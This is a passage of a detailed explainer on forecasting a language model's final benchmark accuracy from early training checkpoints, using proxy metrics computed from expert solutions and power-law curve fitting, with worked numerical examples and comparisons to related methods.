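# Forecasting a language model's benchmark accuracy from early training checkpoints with power laws and proxy metrics

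## Why predict a model's benchmark score before training ends

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training a large one takes weeks on hundreds of chips, and its developers then judge it largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark forecasting means estimating those final scores while most of the training still lies ahead. Extending the trend in a partly trained model's scores often works badly, because early scores can be almost useless for predicting the final ones. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) propose tracking a proxy metric instead, computed from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a worked solution it did not write. They extrapolate this metric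 and then convert it into accuracy.

### Pretraining, loss and compute

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The network processes a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. At intervals, the training software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test like a finished model. A run's checkpoints and the measurements taken at each make up its training trajectory.

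Training directly reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. The loss tends to fall smoothly because it averages over a huge number of predictions, each scored on a continuous scale.

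Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The standard approximation is 6ND, where N is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of tokens processed. A model with 7 billion parameters and batches of 4 million tokens therefore uses about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per step. Within one run, the model's size is fixed and the batch size usually is too, so compute is proportional to steps, and "18 times the compute" means "18 times as many steps".

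### Why early accuracy is a poor guide

Downstream accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. On multiple-choice questions, its floor is the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a school science test that asks what Earth's core is mainly made of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything.

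That last operation discards most of the evidence of learning. In an invented benchmark of four such questions, an early checkpoint gives the right option a probability of 10% on three questions and 40% on the fourth, where it is the most probable option. The score is 25%, exactly chance. Further training raises the right option to 35% on the first three questions, but one wrong option on each still has 40%. The average probability of the right answer has roughly doubled, from 17.5% to 36%, yet the score is still 25%. A little more training could then make the right option the most probable on all three and lift the score to 100%, a jump that nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores alone.

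Real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions that a model starts answering correctly at different times, so their curves are less abrupt, but the mechanism is the same. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced it question by question in five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to one, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further. It weakens because these scores also depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. For example, a model that gives the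 right answer a 40% probability scores a point if the other 60% is split evenly among three wrong options, but scores nothing if one wrong option gets all of it.

A proxy metric that leaves out the wrong answer options can be smooth for that reason, but the omission adds uncertainty when converting the proxy to accuracy.

The question format also affects how early progress becomes visible. An evaluator can label the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", or can put each answer's text after the question and compare the probabilities of those texts (the cloze format). Gu and colleagues plotted accuracy in both formats for an earlier 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. In the lettered format the model stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, while the cloze format already showed progress, so the model evidently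 had some of the knowledge well before it could answer by letter. Later the cloze curve levelled off and the lettered one overtook it.

Accuracy is also noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, an October 2026 study of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, reports that scores on individual tasks vary considerably from checkpoint to checkpoint, while a probability-based measure shows smoother trends. Testing is also slow when a benchmark requires the model to write out its answers. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional evaluation of one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint takes about an hour. Testing time is a weaker reason to predict scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, because the model doesn't have to write out answers.

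### The forecasting problem and the decisions behind it

A developer has measurements from checkpoints up to step t (losses, proxy values, perhaps some accuracies) and wants to predict the accuracy at a much later step T. The early checkpoints used in the fit are the fitting window, and the ratio T/t is the horizon. The forecast's error is the absolute difference between the predicted accuracy and the accuracy measured at the checkpoint at T, which is left out of the fit.

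The most obvious use of such a forecast is to decide whether to stop training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which they price at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went into pretraining and two short stages that follow it. A developer who learned after one-eighteenth of a pretraining run that the result would disappoint could save 94% of that run's compute by stopping. Liu and colleagues point out that developers who see one ability lagging can instead change the mixture of training data. Forecasts also help developers choose between corpora or architectures. OpenAI adds in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

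These uses need different degrees of precision. If a run is heading for 40% accuracy and the developer needs 60%, a forecast that is off by five points still shows that the run will fall short. But a five-point error is too large for choosing between two data mixtures that would end two points apart, unless it shifts both forecasts about equally.

### Along one run or across many models

Most work on forecasting extrapolates across models. Developers train a series of small models to the end, fit a curve to their final results, and read off the value for a larger model. In the best-known case, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, "without use of any partial results" from the GPT-4 run. It also predicted the pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems,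 from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so the forecasts left out the 15 hardest.

The relations that such forecasts rely on are known as scaling laws, and they began with loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace them from early studies of how models improve with more data to the work of Kaplan and others in 2020, who showed that pretraining loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 Hoffmann and others popularised the usual form,

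L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers then tried to carry this regularity over to benchmarks. Some fitted accuracy to loss. Others went in two stages, from compute to a quantity such as the log-probability of the correct answer and from there to accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues for dropping the middle stage and fitting accuracy to the training budget directly. The record is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

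Extrapolating along one run uses the early checkpoints of a single model that is already at its final size. It avoids the need for a series of small models, which are hard to train well enough for the purpose. In the 2026 experiments of Lourie and colleagues, no scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and an accurate one appeared only with 256. However, extrapolating along one run gives a forecast only after the expensive run has begun. An early checkpoint is also an unfinished model, since the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, normally comes down only later in the run.

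The distinction also matters for the case against loss. Patel and colleagues object that models with nearly identical loss can differ sharply on benchmarks, but their observation compares different models. Lourie and colleagues cite experiments in which models with equal loss had equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, which it largely does within one run. Loss may therefore track accuracy quite well along a single run. It is doubtful, though, whether the early checkpoints show enough of the relation to extrapolate it, and a proxy is worth the trouble only if it does better on that point.

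### The method in two steps

The first step is to extrapolate the proxy over time. Suppose a proxy is 0.50 after 20,000 steps, 0.56 after 40,000 and 0.60 after 80,000. Each doubling adds two-thirds of the previous gain. If that pattern holds, the proxy will reach about 0.665 at step 1.4 million and eventually level off at 0.68.

The second step converts the proxy value into an accuracy. Suppose the same three checkpoints scored 40%, 46% and 50% on the benchmark. A straight line fitted to the pairs of proxy value and accuracy, the simplest predictor-accuracy curve, gives 56.5% for a proxy value of 0.665. Patel and colleagues use a more flexible curve. They test each step in a separate experiment, and in one of them they forecast 18-fold ahead.

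An error in the first step carries into the second. According to *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026), a short note on the work, the accuracy forecast in the second step applies "when a handful of early benchmark scores are available". Those scores must be above chance, because if every checkpoint in the fitting window scores at chance, there is no change in accuracy to relate to the proxy, even if the proxy rises smoothly.

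### OLMo-3-7B and OLMES

Nearly all the evidence on using this method along a training run comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B. It is the smaller of two base models released in 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. It has 7 billion parameters and trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 1.4 million steps. Most developers publish only final weights, if any, but Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints and the data. Patel and colleagues chose the model because its public checkpoints, from pretraining and from the later stages that turn it into a reasoning model, are close enough together for curve fitting. The choice is sensible, but it limits the findings to one architecture and one size.

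They used the ten multiple-choice benchmarks of OLMES for the accuracy forecasts. OLMES is an evaluation standard that fixes the prompts, the worked examples shown to the model and the scoring rules. A standard is needed because these choices change scores a great deal. Gu and colleagues note that published ARC Challenge results for Llama-3 8B were 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% when the model chose the letter of an answer. The table gives the chance level of each benchmark and the scores they measured for a weak 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia-1B, and for OLMo-7B-0424, a predecessor of OLMo-3-7B.

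| Benchmark | Subject | Options | Chance | Pythia-1B | OLMo-7B-0424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | school science, harder | 4 | 25% | 31.4% | 66.9% |
| ARC Easy | school science, easier | 4 | 25% | 63.4% | 83.6% |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 2 | 50% | 56.8% | 85.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 5 | 20% | 50.9% | 85.8% |
| HellaSwag | likeliest continuation | 4 | 25% | 48.0% | 80.1% |
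| MMLU | 57 subjects | 4 | 25% | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 4 | 25% | 40.4% | 68.6% |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 2 | 50% | 68.9% | 80.3% |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 3 | 33% | 46.4% | 76.1% |
| WinoGrande | resolving pronouns | 2 | 50% | 52.7% | 73.6% |

Even the weak model is clearly above chance on most of these, so early checkpoints have a fair chance of giving the second step something to fit. They would be much less likely to do so on competition mathematics. Two features of the suite can still make forecasting harder. The OLMES rules score each model in both formats and keep the better result, so an accuracy curve can bend where the lettered format overtakes the cloze one, which has little to do with the model's knowledge. The suite also includes BoolQ, which Ettinger and colleagues dropped from their own development suite because models usually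 swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

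## How a proxy metric is computed from expert solutions

To compute a checkpoint's proxy value, an evaluator needs the benchmark's problems and an expert solution to each. A person or a strong model writes these solutions, which include the reasoning as well as the answer. Patel and colleagues append each solution to its problem and run the combined text through the checkpoint in a single forward pass, without generating any text. At each position in the solution, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the token the expert wrote.

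Each comparison yields two numbers. The core metric mₜ describes the prediction at position t, for example by recording whether the expert's token was the model's first choice. The weight wₜ sets how much that position counts. The proxy value for one solution is the weighted average

Φ = s · (Σ mₜwₜ) / (Σ wₜ),

where both sums run over the solution's tokens and s is +1 or −1, whichever makes a higher value mean a better model. Cross-entropy, for instance, gets −1. The value for the whole benchmark is the plain average of Φ over its problems, so every problem counts equally however long its solution is.

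### Ten core metrics and eight weightings

The library contains ten core metrics. In the table, p is the probability that the model gave to the expert's token.

| Core metric | Value at one token |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p |
| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 (four metrics) | 1 if the expert's token is among the model's k most probable tokens, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy | how widely the model spreads its probability, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal for every token) |
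| Rank | the place of the expert's token in the model's order of probability |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank |
| Margin | the highest probability of any token, minus p |
| Wrong-confidence | the highest probability of any token if that token is not the expert's, otherwise 0 |

Entropy is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) / log V, where the sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary. It is the only core metric that does not depend on what the expert wrote at that position.

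| Weighting | Weight of one token |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 |
| Probability | p |
| Expert-disagreement | 1 − p |
| Entropy | H |
| Inverse entropy | 1 − H |
| Frequency | f, the token's frequency in all the expert solutions |
| Inverse frequency | 1 − f |
| Gaussian | close to 1 if the token's loss is near the solution's average, and smaller the further away it is |

Each core metric can be combined with any of the eight weightings, which gives 80 proxies, and all of them can be computed from one forward pass per problem. Cross-entropy with uniform weights is the ordinary loss, measured on expert solutions instead of web text. Five of the weightings (all except uniform, frequency and inverse frequency) depend on the model's predictions, so the weights change during training, and that alone can change a proxy's value.

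### An example with five tokens

Suppose a problem asks for the speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours, and the expert solution contains "180 / 3 = 60". The predictions and frequencies below are invented.

| Expert's token | Its probability | Highest probability of any token | Its rank | Its frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.01 |
| / | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 |
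| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.05 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.01 |

The model's top-ranked token matches the expert's token at three of the five positions, so top-1 accuracy with uniform weights is 0.60. Inverse-frequency weighting gives the five tokens weights of 0.99, 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.99, which add up to 4.63. The three matched tokens have a combined weight of 2.65, so the score is 2.65/4.63, or 0.57. This is lower than 0.60 because the model missed the two rarest tokens, which have the highest weights.

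Weighting the same hits and misses differently changes top-1 accuracy to 0.95 with frequency weights, 0.88 with probability weights and 0.32 with expert-disagreement weights. The choice of weights also determines which improvements raise the proxy most. If a later checkpoint also ranked "60" first, the uniform score would rise by 20 points but the frequency-weighted score by only 3. Probability weighting can even raise the score when the model gets worse. If the model's probability for "60" halved to 0.05, that miss would count for less and the score would rise from 0.88 to 0.90.

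The example exaggerates what inverse-frequency weighting does, since no token makes up a fifth of ordinary text. If f is a token's share of all tokens and the commonest one accounts for 5%, the weights run only from 0.95 to 1, and the proxy is almost identical to the uniform one. Patel and colleagues describe inverse-frequency top-1 accuracy as a measure of agreement at rare tokens only. That is stronger than their formula supports, because 1 − f leaves common tokens at nearly full weight. (Weights of 1/f would have done what they describe.)

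### Practical choices

Only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution count towards the proxy. Patel and colleagues found that this worked better than using the full text, possibly because long reasoning traces often begin with false starts, while the end usually contains the final argument and the answer. Since the cut-off was chosen for its results, it is another setting that might need adjusting for other models or benchmarks.

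They also keep expert solutions that reach a wrong answer, to imitate a realistic, imperfect expert. This is reasonable because every checkpoint gets the same text, and much of a failed solution is still competent writing about the right problem. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. It scores small models on similar texts with a method called rBridge, and in its preliminary experiments, removing the wrong solutions improved the results very little. It is still an open question how bad an expert can be before the proxy stops working.

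When there are several experts, the evaluator averages each proxy over them. For the hard reasoning benchmarks, the experts were the open-weight models Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B. For pretraining checkpoints on those benchmarks, a one-sentence instruction to think step by step comes between the problem and the expert solution.

The expert has to supply only text, so it can be a person or a commercial model whose owner does not reveal its probabilities. Patel expects a handful of expert solutions to be easier to get than access to the full test, which may involve human graders or special software. The same solutions work for every checkpoint, so they have to be paid for only once. Koh's team paid less than $10 per benchmark.

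Computing the proxy metric once takes under 5 minutes on a machine with four H100 GPUs. Generating one set of answers to 100 problems takes about 2 hours with reasoning models, which could write up to 28,000 tokens per answer. On multiple-choice benchmarks the proxy saves little time, so it is worth using only if it is easier to extrapolate than accuracy.

### Why agreement can rise before accuracy

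When a model solves a problem unaided, it builds on its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the solution. In a forward pass over an expert solution, the model predicts each token from the expert's preceding tokens instead of its own. It may therefore predict the later steps well even if it could never have found the right approach itself.

A model's per-step agreement with expert solutions can improve substantially while its benchmark accuracy barely changes. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, any wrong step is fatal, and the model gets each step right independently with the same probability. At 90% per step, it completes 0.003% of solutions. At 95% it completes 0.6%, and at 99% it completes 37%. On a benchmark of 100 problems, improving from 90% to 95% per step would add less than one solved problem on average, even though it is more than half the improvement needed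 to reach 99%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can recover from mistakes and most problems have more than one good solution.

A proxy metric also uses many more observations than accuracy does. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so if a model attempts each one once and solves half, its accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Thirty expert solutions of 1,000 tokens each provide 30,000 token predictions. Predictions within one solution are far from independent, so the gain in precision is smaller than it would be with 30,000 independent observations, but it should still be considerable.

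However, a model can agree more closely with an expert solution without getting better at the hard step, because many of the solution's tokens are punctuation, stock phrases or numbers copied from a few lines earlier. Patel and colleagues propose the early signal as an explanation for why the proxies work on very small models. Their two ranking experiments test whether the proxies predict accuracy, but do not measure how much of the signal comes from the crucial steps.

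### Ranking 18 finished models

In the first experiment, Patel and colleagues tried to rank 18 open-weight reasoning models on a benchmark without running it. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment covered six benchmarks: AIME and HMMT (competition mathematics), USACO (competitive programming), and GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (advanced academic questions). Patel and colleagues measured success by the Spearman correlation between the predicted order of the models and their order by accuracy. This correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

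They set aside two of the six benchmarks and used the accuracies of a random 60% of the models on the other four to choose a proxy or fit a combination of proxies. Then they ranked all 18 models on the two held-out benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 pairs of benchmarks and for 20 random draws of models.

| Ranking by | Mean Spearman correlation | What the evaluator learns from the other four benchmarks |
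|---|---|---|
| Loss on generic web text | 0.36 | nothing |
| rBridge | 0.33 | nothing |
| One proxy | 0.54 | which of the 80 to use |
| Three proxies | 0.78 | which three to use, and their coefficients |
| All 80 proxies, in a linear RankSVM | 0.81 | 80 coefficients |

A RankSVM takes pairs of models and fits coefficients so that the better model in each pair gets the higher score.

The correlations of 0.81 for the learned combination and 0.36 for loss on web text are not a like-for-like comparison, as the last column shows. Loss on web text uses no benchmark scores, while the learned combination depends on scores from four related benchmarks, and most of the models in each test were also in the sample used to fit it. Models that are strong on some reasoning benchmarks tend to be strong on others, so ranking the models by their average accuracy on the four known benchmarks might also do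 well. The comparison doesn't test this, because both of its baselines are losses. The learned combination also needs a fair amount of data. With three benchmarks set aside and half the models, its correlation was 0.74.

**Training-time forecasts use single proxies, so the figure of 0.81 does not apply to them.** For each benchmark, the forecaster uses the checkpoints inside the fitting window to select one of the 80 proxies, then extrapolates it. Single proxies were much weaker at ranking models, and poor selection was only part of the reason. When Patel's team selected with full knowledge of all the scores on all six benchmarks, the best single proxy still averaged only 0.62, while the best combination of three reached 0.88.

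The 0.54 and 0.62 figures don't measure how well a proxy forecasts accuracy during training. The 18 models differ in architecture, training data, post-training and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), so a proxy that ranks them badly could still track accuracy very well within a single training run.

When the procedure could use only one proxy, it picked inverse-frequency top-1 accuracy 32% of the time and uniform top-1 accuracy another 16%. If these two are near-duplicates, as the formula suggests, almost half of the selections relied on essentially the same ranking signal, which is how often the model's most probable token is the expert's token.

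On MMLU-Pro, accuracy correlated more weakly with ordinary loss on the expert solutions (−0.27) than with loss on web text (−0.52). The correlations are negative because lower loss is better. Switching from web text to expert solutions alone therefore did not help with this benchmark, and the choice of statistic must have mattered a great deal. Different tokenisers may partly explain the weaker correlation, since they split the same solution into different tokens, which makes per-token losses hard to compare.

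### Ranking 25 pretraining corpora

The second experiment is closer to training-time forecasting, because the models being compared differ much less. It uses models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built for *DataDecide*, a study of how developers should choose training data. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, using three random seeds. The average OLMES accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models determines the true ranking of the corpora, and the task is to predict that ranking from much smaller models.

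Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of corpora for which the same corpus produces the better model at both small and large scale. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters gets about 80% right. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried achieved higher decision accuracy for the same compute.

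Patel and colleagues computed their proxies on models with 4 to 90 million parameters, using Llama-3.3-70B as the expert. The best proxy, frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy, reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 at about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, which is what the smallest models use. Each model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 4-million-parameter model uses (4 million / 1 billion)² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter target. Benchmark accuracy does as well only when the small models use more than a tenth of the target's compute, roughly 10,000 times as much as the proxy needs.

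This is impressive evidence that expert solutions carry information about models that can barely answer the questions. However, the result is for the best of 80 proxies, and the team says it selected among them after the fact. Someone picking a proxy in advance might do worse. Some of the 300 comparisons are also nearly ties. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some corpora, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks.

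The winning proxy gives most of its weight to common tokens, whereas the one preferred for ranking finished models gives slightly more weight to rare tokens. This difference is probably due to the strength of the models being compared. Networks with 4 million parameters get few rare tokens right, so they differ mainly on common tokens. Nearly all good reasoning models predict the common tokens, so only harder tokens distinguish them. Because a model gets stronger during training, a proxy that clearly separates early checkpoints may be close to its ceiling by the later ones.

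### What other cheap signals require

Several other measurements avoid written answers too, but they need different inputs.

| Signal | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct answer | the benchmark's correct answers |
| Proxy metrics | the text of expert solutions |
| rBridge | expert solutions and the expert model's probability for each token |
| Hidden-state probe | the model's internal activations, and a large set of its own graded answers |

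The simplest proxy metric is the likelihood of the correct answer. Magnusson and colleagues tried several versions, including the probability of the correct option and its margin over the most probable wrong one. Such measures let them predict more than 80% of decisions on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks with 0.01% of the target model's compute. On five of the ten OLMES tasks, raw probabilities from the smaller models led to better decisions than accuracy or measures that penalise probability on wrong answers. One raw measure was the total probability of all the options, right and wrong. A model can raise that total without learning which option is correct, so mere familiarity with this kind of text seems to be a useful predictor at small scales.

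The gain from a proxy metric can be large on tasks that small models cannot do at all. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced the usual score with the loss per byte on the correct answer. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares real differences between models with random fluctuation, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (programming tasks).

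A short answer gives the evaluator little to measure, though, so rBridge uses a reasoning trace from a frontier model. Koh and colleagues compute a small model's loss at each token of the trace and multiply it by the probability that the frontier model gave to that token. This is meant to give the essential steps more weight than formatting and turns of phrase, because a strong model should assign them higher probabilities. Since the two models may split text differently, the method spreads the frontier model's probabilities over letters and averages them within each of the small model's tokens. It then rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1.

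Weighting by the expert's probabilities requires an expert whose probabilities are available, which rules out people and some commercial models. The code in LLM360's public *rBridge* repository scores only the passages tagged as important in the text, and lists the probability weighting as "coming soon".

In one experiment, Koh's team paired a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter model at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They then fitted curves that predict the large model's accuracy from the small model's score. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve explains, and the error is for points left out of the fit.

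| Measurement on the small model | R² | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 | 3.7 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own reference answers | 0.485 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the reasoning trace, unweighted | 0.867 | 1.46 |
| rBridge | 0.874 | 1.38 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the reasoning trace rather than the weights. The benchmark's own reference answers did nearly as well on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with an R² of about 0.86 on each, but their R² was below 0.21 on three multiple-choice benchmarks. This is probably because the two mathematics sets come with worked solutions.

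Koh's team followed the same pair of models through training, with the same data and tokeniser throughout, whereas the ranking of 18 models, in which rBridge and plain loss on expert solutions did poorly, compared unrelated models. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Under conditions like those of a single run, even unweighted loss on expert solutions tracks accuracy closely, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate proxies and is harder to beat than loss on web text. Koh's fits do not establish that this loss predicts accuracy beyond the fitted range, because they used five-fold cross-validation, in which most test points lie inside that range.

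The relation between loss and accuracy can also shift when the data change. Koh and colleagues fitted their curves on one corpus and applied them unchanged to models trained on another. On four benchmarks, the predictions for a 7-billion-parameter model were off by 1.4 points or less, but on CommonsenseQA the prediction was 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%.

A hidden-state probe uses only the question, not an expert solution. Liu and colleagues feed the question to a checkpoint and train a small second network to estimate, from the checkpoint's internal activations, the probability that the checkpoint would answer correctly. To produce the training data, the checkpoint first generates answers to many questions and a program grades them. The study used almost 30,000 questions across six benchmarks, with eight attempts at each. For a base OLMo-3-7B checkpoint, generating and grading the answers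 took 5.9 hours, and training the probe took another 2.5. The probe then cut the time per checkpoint from 0.78 hours to 0.05, so it saves time overall after about a dozen checkpoints.

The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher estimate than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe averaged 0.789 at step 800,000, while a linear probe and a regression on the model's loss both scored about 0.58. A probe of the same design trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.751 on the final checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, a model from another developer, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.743 at step 2.63 million. A different design, which attaches small trainable adjustments to the checkpoint's weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the OLMo run.

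A probe transferred to a later checkpoint needs that checkpoint's activations, so it can estimate accuracy there only after training has reached that point. The probe is a fast substitute for running the benchmark, but a developer would still have to extrapolate its estimates to forecast accuracy.

AUROC also depends only on how a probe orders individual questions within a benchmark, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still misjudge the overall score. In one test, Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. Its true average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, while its AUROC hardly changed. On Apertus-8B, the mean squared error of the probe from step 400,000 rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the end of training. For a forecaster extending a curve of accuracies, this drift in the estimates is a bigger problem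 than imperfect ordering of the questions.

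## Fitting a power law to early checkpoints

A proxy metric describes only checkpoints that already exist. To predict its value later in the run, a forecaster has to assume that it will go on changing in some regular way. Patel and colleagues assume a power law,

f(t) = a − b t^(−c),

where t is the training step and the forecaster estimates three positive numbers, a, b and c, from the fitting window. The curve always rises, and it rises ever more slowly.

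### What the three parameters do

The ceiling a is the value the curve approaches but never reaches. For a proxy such as top-1 accuracy, a should be below 1, because an expert could have phrased many steps in several ways and no model can always guess which one the expert chose.

The exponent c sets how fast the gap to the ceiling closes. Each doubling of t multiplies the gap by 2^(−c), so the gap shrinks by 19% per doubling if c is 0.3 and by 29% if c is 0.5. Shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many steps if c is 0.5, and about 2,150 times as many if c is 0.3.

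The coefficient b is the gap at t = 1, so its value depends on the unit of time. A curve with c = 0.3 and b = 0.60 when t counts thousands of steps has b = 4.77 when t counts single steps. Forecasters don't usually fit curves to the first step of training, so b has little meaning by itself.

Subtracting the curve from its ceiling and taking logarithms gives

log(a − f(t)) = log b − c log t,

which is a straight line with slope −c when both axes are logarithmic. In the earlier example of a proxy at 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60 with a ceiling of 0.68, the gaps are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08. Each is two-thirds of the one before, so the three points lie exactly on a line, and c is 0.585.

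Such a plot is a weaker check than it looks, because the forecaster must choose a ceiling before drawing it. With a ceiling of 0.75, the gaps would be 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15. The successive ratios would be 0.76 and 0.79, which are close enough that the plotted line would still look nearly straight.

The form comes from work on loss, where researchers use the same curve upside down, with loss falling towards a floor as a power of t. It is not obvious why an average over many tokens should follow a power law. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) sets out three possible explanations for loss: the overall dynamics of training produce the power law, each token's loss falls as a power law, or the model learns different tokens at different times. The paper appears, from the title, to favour the third. That explanation would suit top-k accuracy well, because each token is either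 a hit or a miss, so a smooth curve has to come from thousands of tokens switching at different times. But the curve would then be a power law only if the switching times had the right distribution, which is not guaranteed for a particular benchmark and proxy.

### How least squares finds the values

Least squares picks the a, b and c that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − a + b tᵢ^(−c))²,

where yᵢ is the proxy measured at step tᵢ and the sum runs over the checkpoints in the fitting window. Only c makes this difficult. Once c has a fixed value, t^(−c) is just a number for each checkpoint, and fitting the curve means drawing the best straight line through the points (t^(−c), y). The intercept of that line is a and its slope is −b, and both follow from the textbook formulas for linear regression. The forecaster can therefore try many values of c, solve for a and b each time, and keep the combination with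 the smallest sum of squares. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe a published method for loss curves that exploits the same shortcut.

Suppose four checkpoints, at 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps, have proxy values of 0.499, 0.556, 0.602 and 0.639. The search below uses t in thousands of steps. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared distance between the curve and the four points.

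| c | Best a | Best b | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.249 | 0.939 | 0.0034 |
| 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.653 | 0.0018 |
| 0.3 | 0.801 | 0.602 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 | 0.712 | 0.681 | 0.0029 |

The best value is c = 0.3, and a finer grid would refine it. If the proxy is a top-k accuracy, the forecaster can reject c = 0.1 without looking at the errors, because its ceiling is 1.249 and a share of tokens cannot exceed 1. Even the poor values fit closely. Every row stays within about half a percentage point of all four measurements, although the ceilings range from 0.71 to 1.25.

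Most people search with a general optimiser, which starts from guessed values for all the parameters and adjusts them together until the error stops falling. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 laws to the losses of published models with a standard least-squares routine. They also tried L-BFGS, the most common alternative in this field, but found it slower and often could not get it to converge.

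Some researchers avoid the problem by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line to them. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found this very common. They advise against it because the logarithm exaggerates errors at small values. In the example with gaps of 0.18 and 0.08, an error of 0.01 in the proxy changes the first gap by 6% and the second by 12%. A line fitted to the logarithms would therefore be most sensitive to noise in the latest checkpoints, which are nearest to the forecast.

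### Choosing one proxy out of 80

Many of the 80 proxies will not follow a power law on a given benchmark. Some may rise and then fall, which the formula does not allow. Patel and colleagues let the early checkpoints decide which proxy to extrapolate:

1. Compute all 80 proxies at every checkpoint in the fitting window.
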